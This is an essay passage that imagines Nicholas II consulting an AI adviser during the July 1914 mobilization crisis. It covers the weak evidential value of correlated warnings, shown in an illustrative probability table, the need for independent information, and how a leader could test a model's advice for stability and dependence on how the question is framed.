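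Such agreement may be worth little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose Nicholas thinks there is an even chance that keeping the partial order for another day would do serious harm. The staff wants general mobilization, so it would warn him 95 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 70 per cent if it is not. A separate check is right 90 per cent of the time in either case.

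| What Nicholas hears | Chance that the danger is real |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The staff warns him | 58% |
| A second adviser repeats the staff's warning | 58% |
| A separate check agrees with the staff | 92% |
| A separate check finds no danger | 13% |

The staff's warning is only weak evidence, because Nicholas would probably have heard it whether or not it was true. A second AI system that read only the General Staff's summary would add little, like an adviser who repeated the warning. Buying the second system from another company would help if the first had reasoned badly, but not if both had received the same false account of the railways.

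A useful second system would therefore have needed its own information, such as the French officers' estimates of Russian railway traffic and readiness. Nicholas could then have learned from it that switching plans after one or two days would do limited harm, because the corps from Moscow and Kazan would hardly begin to leave before about the tenth day. He could not have learned from it whether Warsaw's reservists were about to join the wrong regiments, because that depended on lists held by Russian officials. The French also wanted Russia to attack Germany quickly, so anyone using their figures would have had to separate the measurements from the advice.

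### Questions a leader could ask directly

The optimistic case for AI advisers is that a leader could do much of this checking alone. With the mobilization tables and a system that could read them, Nicholas could have asked which trains would already have left if he ordered general mobilization the following evening, or two days later. He could also have asked what he could do in the meantime to make the switch easier. The answers to these ordinary questions would have replaced a warning of catastrophe with an estimate of the disruption each delay would cause.

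If Nicholas II had had an AI adviser, he could have consulted it without the General Staff's permission. Yanushkevich and Sazonov agreed on their position before telephoning him, but they would have had no part in a private conversation between him and the AI. Leaders can now consult AI this way. The World Peace Foundation essay *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* discusses the role of AI in strategic decisions, including what a president might have learned from a publicly available model.

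A leader could also offset some of the weaknesses the experiments found. Asking the same question five times would show whether the advice was stable. Asking for several plans, and then for any missing from the list, would produce more unusual ones. A short instruction to consider de-escalation might correct a tendency to escalate. A leader could do all of this in an evening without technical training.

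The question put to an AI adviser would need careful wording. If Sazonov had typed it, he would probably have begun by saying that Germany had already decided to fight, and a model that accepted this would have had little reason to recommend waiting. Nicholas could have asked once with that sentence and once without it. If the recommendation changed, he would have known that it depended on a guess about Germany's intentions, and that the mobilization timetables alone had not determined the answer.

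A model's assessment of German intentions would have relied on much the same telegrams everyone else had. It might have flagged that Bethmann's warning and Wilhelm's messages were hard to reconcile, but Nicholas had already noticed this. Bethmann did not yet know what he would do the next day, so a model could not have determined it.

The experiments are also a poor guide to how a ruler would act on such advice. The cadets earned a little course credit for identifying aircraft, and the models in the crisis games lost nothing when their countries were destroyed. Nicholas would have had to overrule ministers he saw every day, during a crisis in which a mistake could mean losing Poland. He had already overruled them once without AI advice, on the evening of 29 July. A printed schedule showing that he could safely wait until 1 August might have helped him do it again, though Yanushkevich and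 Dobrorolskii would still have had to carry out an order they believed was wrong.
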